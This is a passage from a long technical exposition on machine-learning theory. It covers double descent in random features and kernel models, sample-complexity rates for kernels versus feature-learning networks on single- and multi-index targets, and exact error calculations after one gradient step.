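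The model can therefore learn only the linear part of its target. The nonlinear part acts as additional label noise, even if every label is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in trained networks, where they regarded wrong labels as a stand-in for any mismatch between the target and the model. A random-features model can learn quadratic functions only if n and N grow faster than d.

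### The random features curve

Mei and Montanari's general formula is long, but it becomes short for a linear target β·x with no penalty. Let r = μ*²/μ₁², which is 0.36 for ReLU, and let L be the learnability of each linear direction. When N is above n, L solves

dL + d·rL/(1 − L) = n.

This is the fixed budget from kernel regression. The d linear modes use up the first term and the nonlinear modes use up the second. The excess risk is the sum of two parts:

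- the error of the infinitely wide model, [(1 − L)²‖β‖² + σ²]·n/(n − dL²) − σ²
- the cost of finite width, [(1 − L)‖β‖² + σ²]·n/(N − n).

The first part does not depend on N. The second goes to infinity as N approaches n from above and falls steadily as the network widens.

When N is below n, the budget is N instead of n, and the excess risk is

[(1 − L)‖β‖² + σ²]·n/(n − N) − σ².

This is the error of ordinary least squares with N coefficients, with the part of the target that N random neurons cannot represent added to the noise. That part remains when σ² = 0, so the error peaks at N = n even without label noise, whereas the peak in the isotropic regression came from noise alone.

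The table uses ReLU neurons with d = 100, n = 300, ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1.

| Neurons N | N/n | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 4.52 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 3.86 | 3.08 |
| 270 | 0.9 | 17.2 | 1.77 |
| 300 | 1 | infinite | 1.67 |
| 330 | 1.1 | 17.7 | 1.57 |
| 600 | 2 | 2.19 | 1.14 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| infinite | infinite | 0.46 | 0.46 |

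Without a penalty, the best small network has about 110 neurons, and every network with more than about 450 has a lower error. Isotropic regression does not show this advantage of larger models on a fixed task. As in linear regression, choosing the best penalty at each width removes the peak, and the error then falls steadily as N grows. Mei and Montanari found excellent agreement between their formula and noiseless simulations at n/d = 3, both with almost no penalty and with a small one.

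In their analysis the lowest error always occurs at infinite width, but whether it needs a penalty depends on the noise. At infinite width, the table of kernel values is μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ*²I, apart from a constant. The network therefore makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of ρ = r·d/n. For isotropic inputs, the best penalty is (σ²/‖β‖²)·d/n, as Hastie and colleagues showed. The built-in penalty is already too strong if

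‖β‖²/σ² > 1/r,

and adding more can then only hurt. For ReLU the critical ratio is 2.75. The ratio in the table is 5, so at infinite width the best explicit penalty is zero.

Ridge regression on the 100 raw inputs, with its best penalty, has an excess risk of 0.44, which is lower than any in the table. Widening a random features model helps because it reduces the error caused by a small random first layer, not because it gives the model an ability that linear regression lacked. This also limits what we can conclude from the model about large networks.

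### The variance that diverges

A random features model has three sources of randomness: the training inputs, the random first layer and the label noise. Averaging over them in steps separates their contributions to the error. The noise part is the variation between fits when only the label noise changes. The initialisation part is the variation between first layers on the same inputs, after averaging over the noise. The sampling part is the variation that remains between sets of inputs after averaging over first layers too. The bias is the error of the prediction averaged over all three.

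For the network in the table, the formula splits as follows:

| Neurons N | Bias | Sampling | Initialisation | Label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 7.24 | 10.32 |
| 600 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| infinite | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.32 |

Only the initialisation and noise parts of the error diverge at the threshold. Past the threshold, the bias and the sampling variance do not depend on width. Mei and Montanari average only over the label noise, so their bias includes the initialisation and sampling parts, which is why they report that it diverges too.

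How the error splits into parts depends on the order of averaging. Suppose we train many networks on the same data, each with its own random first layer, and average their predictions. When N is above n, this removes all the error due to finite width, including most of the error attributed to noise near the peak. At N = 330, the excess risk drops from 17.7 to 0.46. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging several trained networks also helps significantly near the threshold. This is some of the better evidence that the peak has a similar cause in both cases.

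Better features cannot remove the noise part. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves that for p at or above n, label noise adds at least

σ²n/(p + 1 − n)

to the expected error of any ridgeless regression whose feature table always has full rank. At p = n this is nσ², or 10,000σ² for 10,000 examples. The bound holds at finite n, without assuming independent features. It covers polynomial kernels and the features of deep random networks with smooth nonlinearities such as tanh. It does not cover features that a network has fitted to the same labels, because the theorem needs the features to be independent of the noise.

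### More than one peak

An error curve can have more than two descents. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) summarises two such results from 2020. In one of them, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli increased the number of training examples for a fixed random features model and found two peaks in the error curve.

The formula above shows where the two peaks come from. One is at n = N. The other can occur at n = d, where the linear parts of the features can just fit the data. At infinite width, noise adds σ²·dL²/(n − dL²) to the excess risk. If the nonlinearity is nearly linear, with r = 0.01, this term is 0.9σ² at n = d/2, 4.5σ² at n = d and 1.0σ² at n = 2d. With ReLU, it is 0.27σ², 0.44σ² and 0.42σ² at the same points, so there is hardly a peak. The remainder in a strongly nonlinear neuron smooths the peak at n = d as a ridge penalty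 would.

Adlam and Pennington studied the neural tangent kernel of networks with finite width. They found the usual peak when the number of weights is proportional to n, and another when it is proportional to n². A network with one hidden layer has about Nd inner weights, so the number of weights is of order n² when N, d and n are of similar size. A network can therefore have far more weights than examples and still be near a peak.

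In October 2026, Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob derived peaks with a different cause. They used linear random features and noiseless labels, but their training data come from groups with different variances. For example, two hospitals might record the same measurements in different units, making the second group's inputs much smaller. Least squares then gives the first group's examples far more weight. As the model grows, it first becomes able to fit the n₁ examples in the first group, which produces a peak at N = n₁. The ordinary peak follows at N = n.

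Take 1,000 examples, split equally between two groups, and 2,000 isotropic inputs, with variance 1 in the first group and 0.0001 in the second. If always predicting zero has an error of 1 in the first group, their limiting formula gives that group these errors:

| Features N | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1.75 | 37.5 | 3.75 | infinite | 1 |

The error curve has K peaks when the examples fall into K groups with widely separated variances and there are more input dimensions than examples. In a simulation with groups of 50, 100, 200 and 250 examples, the peaks appeared near 50, 150, 350 and 600 features, the cumulative group sizes. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also found the extra peak with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where they rescaled one group of inputs and generated the labels from a linear function. These experiments included neither networks that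 learn features nor labels that people assigned, and the variances differed by factors of 1,000 and 100,000.

### When the second descent ends too high

The isotropic and random features formulas both predict the peak, but they differ on whether the second descent reaches an error low enough to be useful. Diffusion models, which generate images, provide a recent test. They learn to remove noise from images by solving a regression problem, which is to predict the noise in a noisy image. Each of the n training images typically appears with many samples of noise, say m, so there are nm regression examples.

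*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) extends the random features calculation to this problem and compares it with trained networks. In the random features model, the test error peaks at a width proportional to nm, but it starts to rise much earlier, at a width proportional to n. After the peak it falls again, to a plateau above its first minimum.

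As in ordinary regression, the variance falls after the peak. The bias keeps growing because the training examples are not independent. They form n clusters, one around each image, and the best denoiser for these clusters pulls noisy images back towards the training images. A larger model approximates that denoiser more closely, so it memorises its training set. The preference for small coefficients still operates, but it leads to the wrong function.

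Urfin and colleagues found the same pattern in U-Nets, a standard type of denoising network, with 29,000 to 240 million weights. They trained the networks on 512 to 8,192 photographs of faces, fixing the noise samples in advance so that m was finite. When they stopped training early, the peak and the plateau disappeared and the largest networks did best. A ridge penalty had the same effect in the random features model.

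In practice m is around 2,000, so the peak occurs at very large model sizes, and practical models are on the rising part of the curve before it. The peak comes from variance, which decreases during the second descent, but the final error also depends on which function the fit approaches, so passing the interpolation threshold does not guarantee good predictions.

### Is the number of parameters the right measure?

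*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) cites Curth and co-authors for the criticism that the number of parameters, the horizontal axis of the double descent curve, may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models. If larger models past the threshold are in some sense simpler, classical statistics would predict the falling test error there.

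Good evidence suggests that larger models can be simpler. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten data points with random ReLU features. The scaled size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* also notes that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible. Effective model complexity is another alternative to counting weights, and it accounts for the labels and the training procedure.

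But changing the axis does not change the error of any model. A random features model with 300 neurons and 300 examples predicts very poorly, however one measures its complexity. The criticism removes the apparent conflict with classical statistics, which was a large part of the original puzzle, but it does not change which models to avoid in practice. For deciding that, the number of fitted coefficients is still the right quantity in a linear model without a penalty.

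### Does the peak matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar also argue that double descent has little direct relevance to applications. They point out that it generally does not appear in studies of how error changes with size in language models and vision transformers. They attribute its absence to regularisation, both explicit and through early stopping and stochastic gradient descent. This agrees with the linear theory, in which a well-chosen penalty removes the peak.

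The size of the data set is probably another reason. Belkin and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a network might need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, since ImageNet has roughly a million images and a thousand classes. Many networks used on ImageNet were smaller, so they were still in the classical regime. A language model that sees most of its text only once or a few times is also unlikely to fit it exactly, in which case there is no threshold to cross.

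Jeffares and van der Schaar credit research on double descent with a new measure of complexity, a heuristic for setting learning rates layer by layer, and a reassessment of memorisation, benign overfitting and the bias-variance trade-off. They object to explanations that cover only double descent. The exact curves do well by this standard, because the same formulas also predict ordinary learning curves and the best penalty.

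The claim that double descent is irrelevant in practice fits large language models well, but it is somewhat too broad. The rising part of the error curve affects diffusion models at realistic sizes, and the peak also causes engineering problems.

Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, reconstructed global sea surface temperatures from a few sensors, using 100 patterns learned from past data. The error often peaked when there were about as many sensors as patterns. This choice is common in that field, and they identify it as the worst possible one. They tested all 16 combinations of four design choices and found no peak when the method included regularisation, or when the measurements had no noise and the 100 patterns described the temperatures completely. As in the random features model, a peak needs both a nearly singular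 fit and something that the fit cannot represent.

### From fixed features to deep networks

For models with fixed features, the theory explains the position and height of the peak, the effect of noise and regularisation, and the error of very wide models. It also matches the qualitative pattern in trained networks, where wrong labels strengthen the peak, early stopping and averaging over several networks reduce it, and more data can increase the error near the threshold. The peak in trained networks therefore probably has much the same cause. When a model can only just fit its training data, the fit amplifies whatever the model cannot represent.

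The formulas do not predict a trained network's threshold, because the threshold depends on the optimiser, the training time and the labels. They also do not give the error in the second descent, because a wider network may learn different features as well as having more of them.

A kernel description of a neural network is least justified around the peak, where the network can barely fit its data. The theorems about lazy training don't cover this region because they require enough weights to fit the data with only small changes to them, and a network that can barely fit its data has to change its weights a lot.

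*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, the November 2026 review, describes the threshold through the set of weights that fit the data exactly, which is empty below the threshold, small and low-dimensional at it, and typically large and connected above it. This description also applies to nonlinear networks, but it does not determine which exact fit training will reach. For particular networks, the review reports rigorous results showing that the change from harmful to benign overfitting depends on the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio. It calls these results the tip of the iceberg. For deep nonlinear networks in general, there is still no counterpart to the formula for random features.

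## How many examples do kernels and networks need?

When the number of training examples n is proportional to the input dimension d, a random features model learns only the linear part of its target. Learning the quadratic part takes on the order of d² examples, and the cubic part takes d³. A wider or deeper network doesn't need fewer examples if its kernel stays fixed. These counts follow from the rotational symmetry of both fully connected networks and isotropic inputs. A network that learns features can need fewer examples when the target depends on only a few directions of the input.

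### Why a kernel learns one degree at a time

When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and the kernel is rotation-invariant, rotating every input changes neither the kernel values nor the input distribution. Any rotated copy of an eigenfunction is therefore also an eigenfunction, with the same eigenvalue. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns x₁x₂ into (x₂² − x₁²)/2. Rotations link all the components of a given degree in this way, so they share one eigenvalue.

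For d = 100, there are 100 linear components. There are 5,050 products of two inputs, but the squares add up to a constant on the sphere, which leaves 5,049 quadratic components. The 171,700 products of three inputs leave 171,600 cubic components, because 100 combinations reduce to linear functions. The number of components of degree k, D_k, is close to d^k/k!.

Because kernel regression has a fixed budget and all D_k components of degree k receive the same share of it on average, each share is at most n/D_k. The test error on a target of degree k is therefore at least (1 − n/D_k)² of its starting value. With 10,000 examples and d = 100, at least 89% of the error on any cubic component remains. For kernel regression, a cubic function of a single input is as hard to learn as one that depends on all 100.

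The table lists learnabilities, calculated using the equation for the effective ridge, for a kernel that gives the same total weight to each of the first three degrees, and again to much higher degrees.

| Examples n (d = 100) | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
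| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

### The staircase and its peaks

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves that these transitions become sharp as d grows. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target with degree up to ℓ. No regression method that uses a rotation-invariant kernel can do better, whatever its loss function. The error plotted against log n/log d therefore falls in steps, one at each whole number. Kernel ridge regression achieves this error with any sufficiently small penalty, even one so small that the model fits its training data almost exactly.

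The theorem holds for each individual target, including very simple ones such as x₁³ − 3x₁. A kernel method needs nearly d³ examples to predict this target better than a constant does. The NTK of a fully connected network of any depth is rotation-invariant if the network's initial weights are Gaussian, so lazy training of such a network also needs nearly d³ examples.

With unlimited data, the error also falls in steps as the number of neurons N grows. For d inputs and N between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), a random features model fits polynomials up to degree ℓ. A model that is instead linearised in the inner weights has Nd coefficients and fits polynomials up to degree ℓ+1. In simulations with 30 and 50 inputs, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the linearised model did no better than a constant prediction when the target was a sum of the cubics x_i³ − 3x_i.

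When n is close to D_r for some degree r, the components of that degree are only partly learned, and the error can peak. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the error there. It builds on a result of Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, who showed that the fit learns the lower degrees fully while the higher degrees act on the kernel table like a ridge penalty. This leaves a linear regression on D_r features. Xiao and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance of these features follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, as if the features were independent.

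The regression at degree r therefore behaves like the isotropic one with γ = D_r/n. Its noise includes the target's higher-degree parts, and with no explicit penalty it has a built-in penalty of

ρ = γ × (kernel weight of all higher degrees)/(kernel weight of degree r).

The peaks are near n = d^r/r!, which at d = 100 is roughly 100, 5,000 and 170,000 examples for r = 1, 2 and 3. The peaks' height depends on how fast the kernel's weights fall from one degree to the next. If each degree has half the weight of the one before, ρ is about 1 at the peak, and the excess risk from noise is 0.17 times the noise variance. This rises to 2.3 times if the weights fall by a factor of 32, and 5.2 times if they fall by a factor of 128.

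In simulations by Xiao and colleagues with 24 inputs and up to 24,000 examples, a kernel whose weights fell by a factor of 32 produced several peaks, closely matching the formula. In a related test with a convolutional kernel, the peaks disappeared when the factor was 2 or 8. The proof assumes that the target's coefficients at degree r and above are random, with no preferred direction, but the simulations suggest that the formula also holds for individual targets.

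The architecture can reduce the number of examples needed even if the kernel stays fixed. The simplest convolutional kernel splits the input into patches and sums a separate kernel for each patch. With six patches of 20 numbers, it has 6 × 1,520 = 9,120 cubic components, while a rotation-invariant kernel on all 120 numbers has 295,120. This reduction applies only when the target is a sum of functions that each depend on a single patch.

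### Targets with a hidden direction

A single-index target depends on the input through one direction:

f*(x) = g(u·x),

where u is an unknown vector of length 1 and g is a function of one variable, called the link function. A multi-index target depends on a few hidden directions, say r of them, through a function of r variables. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, use a more general definition, in which the whole distribution of the response depends on x only through these r projections. Small two-layer networks are multi-index targets, with one direction for each neuron.

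Suppose g(z) = z³ − 3z and d = 100. The target is one of the cubic functions, and a rotation-invariant kernel does not favour it over the others, so it has to estimate 171,600 coefficients. If g is known, however, the target has only about 100 unknowns, the entries of u. A network whose hidden neurons have aligned with u can fit the target as a function of one variable. Ghorbani and colleagues make this comparison for a target that is a single neuron. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on one neuron learns this target efficiently, while both linearised models keep a nonzero error at any width below a given power of d.

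The remaining question is how many examples gradient descent needs to find u.

### The information exponent

The answer depends on how much the response reveals about u when the neuron is still almost at right angles to it. For Gaussian inputs, we can measure this with the Hermite polynomials

He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, …

The information exponent of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of g(z)He_k(z) over a standard normal z is not zero. It is 1 for ReLU, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. It is also 1 for z³, whose Hermite expansion has a linear term, so a target's degree does not determine its exponent.

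Suppose a single neuron, with a weight vector w of length 1, trains on one new example at each step. Its overlap with the hidden direction u is m = w·u. In d = 100 dimensions, a random start gives an overlap of about 1/√d = 0.1. (If the sign is wrong, a different neuron or activation function can work instead.) The average gradient moves w towards u with a strength proportional to m^(k−1), because the first k − 1 Hermite terms contribute nothing. For the cubic target, this factor is m², or about 0.01 at the start.

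The rate for one-pass training follows from comparing this pull with the noise. Let η be the learning rate:

1. Each step raises m by about ηm².
2. Each step also adds a random vector with squared length about η²d, almost all of it at right angles to u. Rescaling w to length 1 then lowers m by about η²dm/2.
3. The gain exceeds the loss only if η is at most about m/d, which is d^(−3/2) at the start.
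4. At this learning rate, m doubles after about 1/(ηm) = d² steps, and later doublings are faster.

For an information exponent k of 3 or more, the same argument gives a rate of d^(k−1). For k = 1 or 2, the rate is d, up to logarithmic factors. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced the exponent and proved these rates. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, recover them from a more general theorem and show that this many steps are necessary and sufficient.

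Replacing the loss at w with its average over nearby weight vectors strengthens the signal relative to the noise. Damian and co-authors showed that this smoothing lowers the number of examples needed to d^(k/2), or d^1.5 for the cubic target. This is the best possible rate for correlational methods, which use the data only through averages of the response multiplied by a function of the input. One-pass gradient descent on squared error is roughly a correlational method, although the correspondence is only heuristic.

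### What reusing data changes

A method that first transforms the response can avoid this limit. For the cubic target without noise, y² is an even function of u·x and the average of y²He₂ is 36, so y² has an information exponent of 2. The average of y³He₁ is 324, so y³ has an information exponent of 1. The generative exponent, which Damian and co-authors introduced in 2024, is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the response can achieve, so it is 1 for this target.

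Nobody has to choose the transformation by hand, because two gradient steps on the same example produce one automatically. Suppose the first step has learning rate η₁. It changes the neuron's input w·x by about η₁d·yg′(w·x), where g′ is now the derivative of the neuron's own activation function. The second gradient is therefore

y·g′(w·x + η₁d·yg′(w·x)),

and expanding it in powers of η₁d gives terms in y², y³ and so on. If η₁d is of order 1, these terms are large enough to matter. For the cubic target, the pull from y² is proportional to m instead of m², which makes it ten times stronger at the start when d = 100, and the pull from y³ does not depend on m at all.

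In 2024, Lee et al. and Arnaboldi et al. showed that using each example twice makes the number of examples needed depend on the generative exponent. For any polynomial link, that number then falls to about d, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the link. Joshi et al. found that changing the loss function can also reduce the number of examples needed. For example, the gradient of the absolute error depends on the sign of the response, and for the cubic target the sign has an information exponent of 1.

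Tsiolis and colleagues show that all this depends on the learning rate. They study a network that first updates its output weight on an example, with learning rate η₁, and then updates its inner weights on the same example. The product of the two updates contains y². For the cubic target, the number of examples needed is about

the smaller of d² and d/η₁².

At d = 100, the number of examples required is 10,000 for a learning rate η₁ of 0.1 or less, about 1,100 for a rate of 0.3, and about 100 for a rate of 1. In a simulation with 50 inputs, the requirement was likewise flat up to a critical learning rate and then fell as 1/η₁².

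Full-batch gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reuses the entire training set throughout training, but the best guarantees for it still depend on the information exponent. This may be because the terms in y² and y³ are too small to help when the learning rate is tiny.

### The cubic target at d = 100

The table compares the methods on g(z) = z³ − 3z, ignoring constants and logarithms.

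| Method | Rate | Examples at d = 100 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rotation-invariant kernel | d³ | 1,000,000 | Inputs uniform on a sphere |
| One-pass gradient descent | d² | 10,000 | Gaussian inputs, squared or correlation loss, a new example at each step |
| One-pass with smoothed loss | d^1.5 | 1,000 | As above, with gradients averaged over nearby weights |
| Two steps on each example | d | 100 | Gaussian inputs, a large enough first step, a suitable polynomial activation function |

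The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual numbers. There are exactly 171,600 cubic components, not a million, and no method could reliably find 100 unknown numbers from only 100 noisy examples.

The rows also measure slightly different things. The kernel's row gives the number of examples needed to reduce the error, while the other three give the number needed to raise the overlap from 1/√d to a value that no longer shrinks as a power of d. Tsiolis and colleagues show that the rest of training, including fitting the output weights, then takes only about d more examples. Their theorem also requires the relevant Hermite coefficients of the activation function and the target to have matching signs, a condition that a randomly chosen activation function can meet with constant probability.

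Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, offer a heuristic that helps explain the difference between the first and last rows. For networks trained with noise and weight decay until they reach equilibrium, they argue that the number of examples must be at least proportional to −log P, where P is the probability that a network with random weights already resembles the target. With a fixed kernel, the random network's coefficient on a component with eigenvalue λ is Gaussian with variance λ, so −log P is about 1/(2λ), which grows as d³ for a cubic component. But the probability that a single random neuron points mostly along u falls exponentially in d, so −log P is only of order d if one such neuron is enough.

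### When one direction reveals the next

With several hidden directions, the order in which the network finds them can matter. Compare two targets, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the projections onto three hidden directions:

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be a neuron's overlaps with these directions. If d = 100, each overlap is about 0.1 at the start. For the first target, the pull towards the third direction is proportional to m₁m₂, which is then about 0.01. The other two pulls are equally weak, so the network has to learn all three directions at once.

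The second target contains z₁ on its own, which pulls the neuron towards the first direction whatever its overlaps are. Once m₁ is close to 1, the pull towards the second direction from z₁z₂ is ten times stronger than at the start. If the neuron then turns to point equally towards both directions, m₁m₂ rises from 0.01 to nearly 0.5, so the pull towards the third direction becomes almost 50 times stronger. The simpler terms therefore make the target easier for the neuron to learn, but they don't help a rotation-invariant kernel, which still needs about d³ examples to learn the cubic term.

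Abbe and co-authors named these staircase targets in 2021. In 2023 they defined the leap, the largest number of new directions the network must find in a single stage. The first target has a leap of 3 and the second a leap of 1. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work as giving a suboptimal rate of about d^leap.

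Zhang and colleagues improve this to about d examples and d² computing time for a broad class of polynomial multi-index targets. No method can learn from fewer examples than a constant times d, so their rate is optimal up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. They use a two-layer network and train the inner weights first, on the whole training set. Near the start, each neuron's weight vector evolves as if training multiplied it again and again by the matrix

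(1/n) Σ ℓ_i x_ix_iᵀ,

where ℓ_i is the derivative of the loss on example i when the network's output is zero. This derivative depends only on the response, so the loss function supplies the transformation. The matrix has large eigenvalues in the hidden directions and smaller ones elsewhere, and repeated multiplication amplifies the difference.

The inner layer has to train long enough to remove the noise from directions other than the hidden ones, but stop before all the neurons point along the single strongest hidden direction and the network loses the other hidden directions. The right number of steps grows with d, so a theory that covers only a fixed number of steps cannot capture this process from a random start.

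The theorem requires the average of the matrix to be nonzero in every hidden direction, which is a substantial restriction. For the cubic target, it rules out every loss that depends only on the size of the error. The derivative of such a loss is an odd function of the response, and the response is an odd function of u·x, so the average is zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can choose a different loss, but this requires some knowledge of the target. They also exclude targets that keep a staircase structure under every transformation of the response, and say it is unclear whether a neural network can reach the same rate on those.

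A similar matrix gives a result with sharp constants. Krzakala and colleagues weight each x_ix_iᵀ by a number or small matrix computed from the response, then take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. They prove that above a critical ratio n/d, this eigenvalue separates from the others and its eigenvector overlaps with the hidden directions. With the best weighting, the critical ratio equals the known threshold for approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that had needed a slightly informed start, which the spectral method does not need. A known constant times d examples can therefore suffice to begin finding the hidden directions in polynomial time, though the spectral method is not a neural network.

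### A gap that grows with depth

So far, the advantage of feature learning has come from the input having many dimensions. In *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) find a different advantage when the input is just an angle on a circle. Their target is built from a tent-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying this function L times in a row gives a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks. A network with L layers of two neurons computes the sawtooth exactly, so each additional layer doubles the number of peaks.

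An NTK learns functions on a circle in order of frequency, and its eigenvalue at frequency k falls as 1/k². Making the network deeper multiplies the eigenvalues by a constant but doesn't change this rate. Ganguli and Constantinescu state that NTK regression therefore needs at least on the order of 4^L examples to learn the sawtooth. The best possible method for networks of the target's size needs between L³ and L⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. At L = 12, these expressions give about 17 million for the kernel and between 1,728 and 20,736 for the best method.

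The gap is exponential, but the base of 4 is too large. According to the kernel error formula, a kernel whose eigenvalues fall as 1/k² learns roughly the first n modes from n examples. With one sine and one cosine at each frequency, there are about 2^L modes up to the sawtooth's main frequency. The kernel therefore needs on the order of 2^L examples, or about 4,000 at L = 12, if there is no noise. Noise multiplies this number by a factor that does not depend on the frequency. The proof reaches 4^L by applying a claimed worst-case bound for all functions with the same kernel norm to one particular function.

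The bounds for the best method assume a noise variance that grows as L². If the kernel has the same noise, the ratio is about 2^L/L², which is 28 at L = 12, compared with the 810 that Ganguli and Constantinescu report. The smaller ratio still supports the main conclusion, because the fixed budget implies that the kernel needs at least roughly 2^L examples.

Gradient descent does not learn this target from the smaller number of examples. In experiments with several architectures and optimisers, every network ended up predicting the average instead of learning the sawtooth once L was about 5 or more. The comparison is therefore between a kernel and the best possible method, and a trained network can do as badly as the kernel.

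A trained network far outperformed the NTK when the target was the product of four out of 30 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. With 10,000 examples, the NTK's error was 1.01, no better than always predicting zero, while a network with 512 hidden neurons reached 0.0000003. The kernel's failure is consistent with the count of components, because it treats all 27,405 products of four inputs alike and had fewer examples than that. The kernel did better on smooth waves with a few oscillations, where its error with 5,000 examples was around 10⁻¹¹ and the network's was around 10⁻⁷.

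### Inputs that are not isotropic

The polynomial staircase depends on the input varying equally in all directions, which is the worst case for a kernel. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so components of the same degree have different eigenvalues, and a kernel can learn those with the largest eigenvalues early.

Rizzi and colleagues calculate how much this helps when the variance along the j-th principal direction is proportional to j^(−α). For α between 0 and 1, the effective dimension grows as d^(1−α) instead of d. If the target is concentrated on the leading directions, the kernel learns the target's degree-k part from about d^(k(1−α)) examples, compared with d^k for isotropic inputs.

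A kernel starts to learn a cubic function of the first principal direction when the function's eigenvalue exceeds the effective ridge κ. If the variances add up to 1, the first is of order d^(−(1−α)), and the eigenvalue is proportional to its cube. The kernel's higher degrees act as a penalty and keep κ at about 1/n, so the eigenvalue exceeds κ once n is greater than d^(3(1−α)). Ignoring constants, at d = 100 that is 1,000,000 examples for α = 0, about 32,000 for α = 0.25 and 1,000 for α = 0.5. The kernel matches the isotropic rate for gradient descent with a smoothed loss at α = 0.5, and the rate for reused data at α = 2/3.

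This saving is available only for some target directions. Rizzi and colleagues consider a direction u whose j-th entry is proportional to j^(−c/2), so a larger c means stronger alignment with the leading directions. The kernel gets the better exponent if α + c is above 1. When α is below 1, the exponent does not improve for a random direction, which has c = 0, or for the last principal direction, and a cubic function of either still needs about d³ examples. These single-index results assume that the kernel's eigenfunctions can be replaced by Hermite polynomials, a conjecture for which Rizzi and colleagues and Karkada and colleagues have numerical evidence.

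With anisotropic inputs, the fit can also learn the target at a smaller sample size than the one where the error peaks. For isotropic inputs, the fit learns all components of degree k at once, at the same sample size where the variance peaks. For anisotropic inputs and an aligned target, it learns the relevant components earlier. Most components of degree k still become learnable only when n is about d^k, and the variance still peaks there, although the peak shrinks as α approaches 1.

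If α is above 1, the effective dimension stays finite as d grows, and the number of components matters much less. The bias then falls as a power of n for targets in a random direction and for targets aligned with the leading directions. Abrupt steps remain only for targets concentrated on the weakest directions.

The full gap in the exponent therefore remains for directions in which the inputs do not have high variance, provided α is below 1. For well-aligned targets, the gap can disappear if the kernel is compared with network rates for isotropic inputs. This comparison favours the kernel, because a network might also learn faster from a high-variance direction. The depth gap is unaffected because inputs on a circle have no low-variance directions.

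## Can the error of a network that learns features be calculated exactly?

The error can be calculated exactly for some simple networks. The rates in the previous section leave out constants, so they do not give a network's test error at a particular sample size. Exact curves are harder to derive when training changes the features, because the features and the errors then depend on the same random data. Researchers have made progress by stopping training after one gradient step, choosing networks that reduce to a known statistical problem, and using approximations from physics. They have proved some of the results below, while others rest on unproved steps that simulations support.

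### One gradient step

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) study a network with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and a single-index target with a nonzero linear part. The numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons grow in proportion. One gradient step on n examples changes the inner weights, and ridge regression then fits the output weights on n new examples. The new examples keep the features independent of the regression data, which makes the calculation much simpler.

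The network starts with mean-field scaling, so its output is close to zero and its error on example i is about y_i. With step size η, the inner weights of neuron j therefore change by about

ηa_j · (1/n) Σ y_i g′(w_j·x_i)x_i.

The derivative g′(w_j·x_i) varies from example to example around an average value μ₁, and most of this variation cancels in the sum. What remains is

ημ₁a_j · Xᵀy/n.

All neurons therefore move along the same line, differing only in the factor a_j, so the matrix of weight changes is nearly rank one. Ba and colleagues prove that its relative difference from a rank-one matrix is at most of order (log n)²/√n.

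The vector Xᵀy/n is a noisy estimate of the hidden direction u. Suppose there is no label noise and the target is erf(u·x), where erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Then the squared cosine of the angle between Xᵀy/n and u is about 0.48 for n = d and 0.90 for n = 10d.

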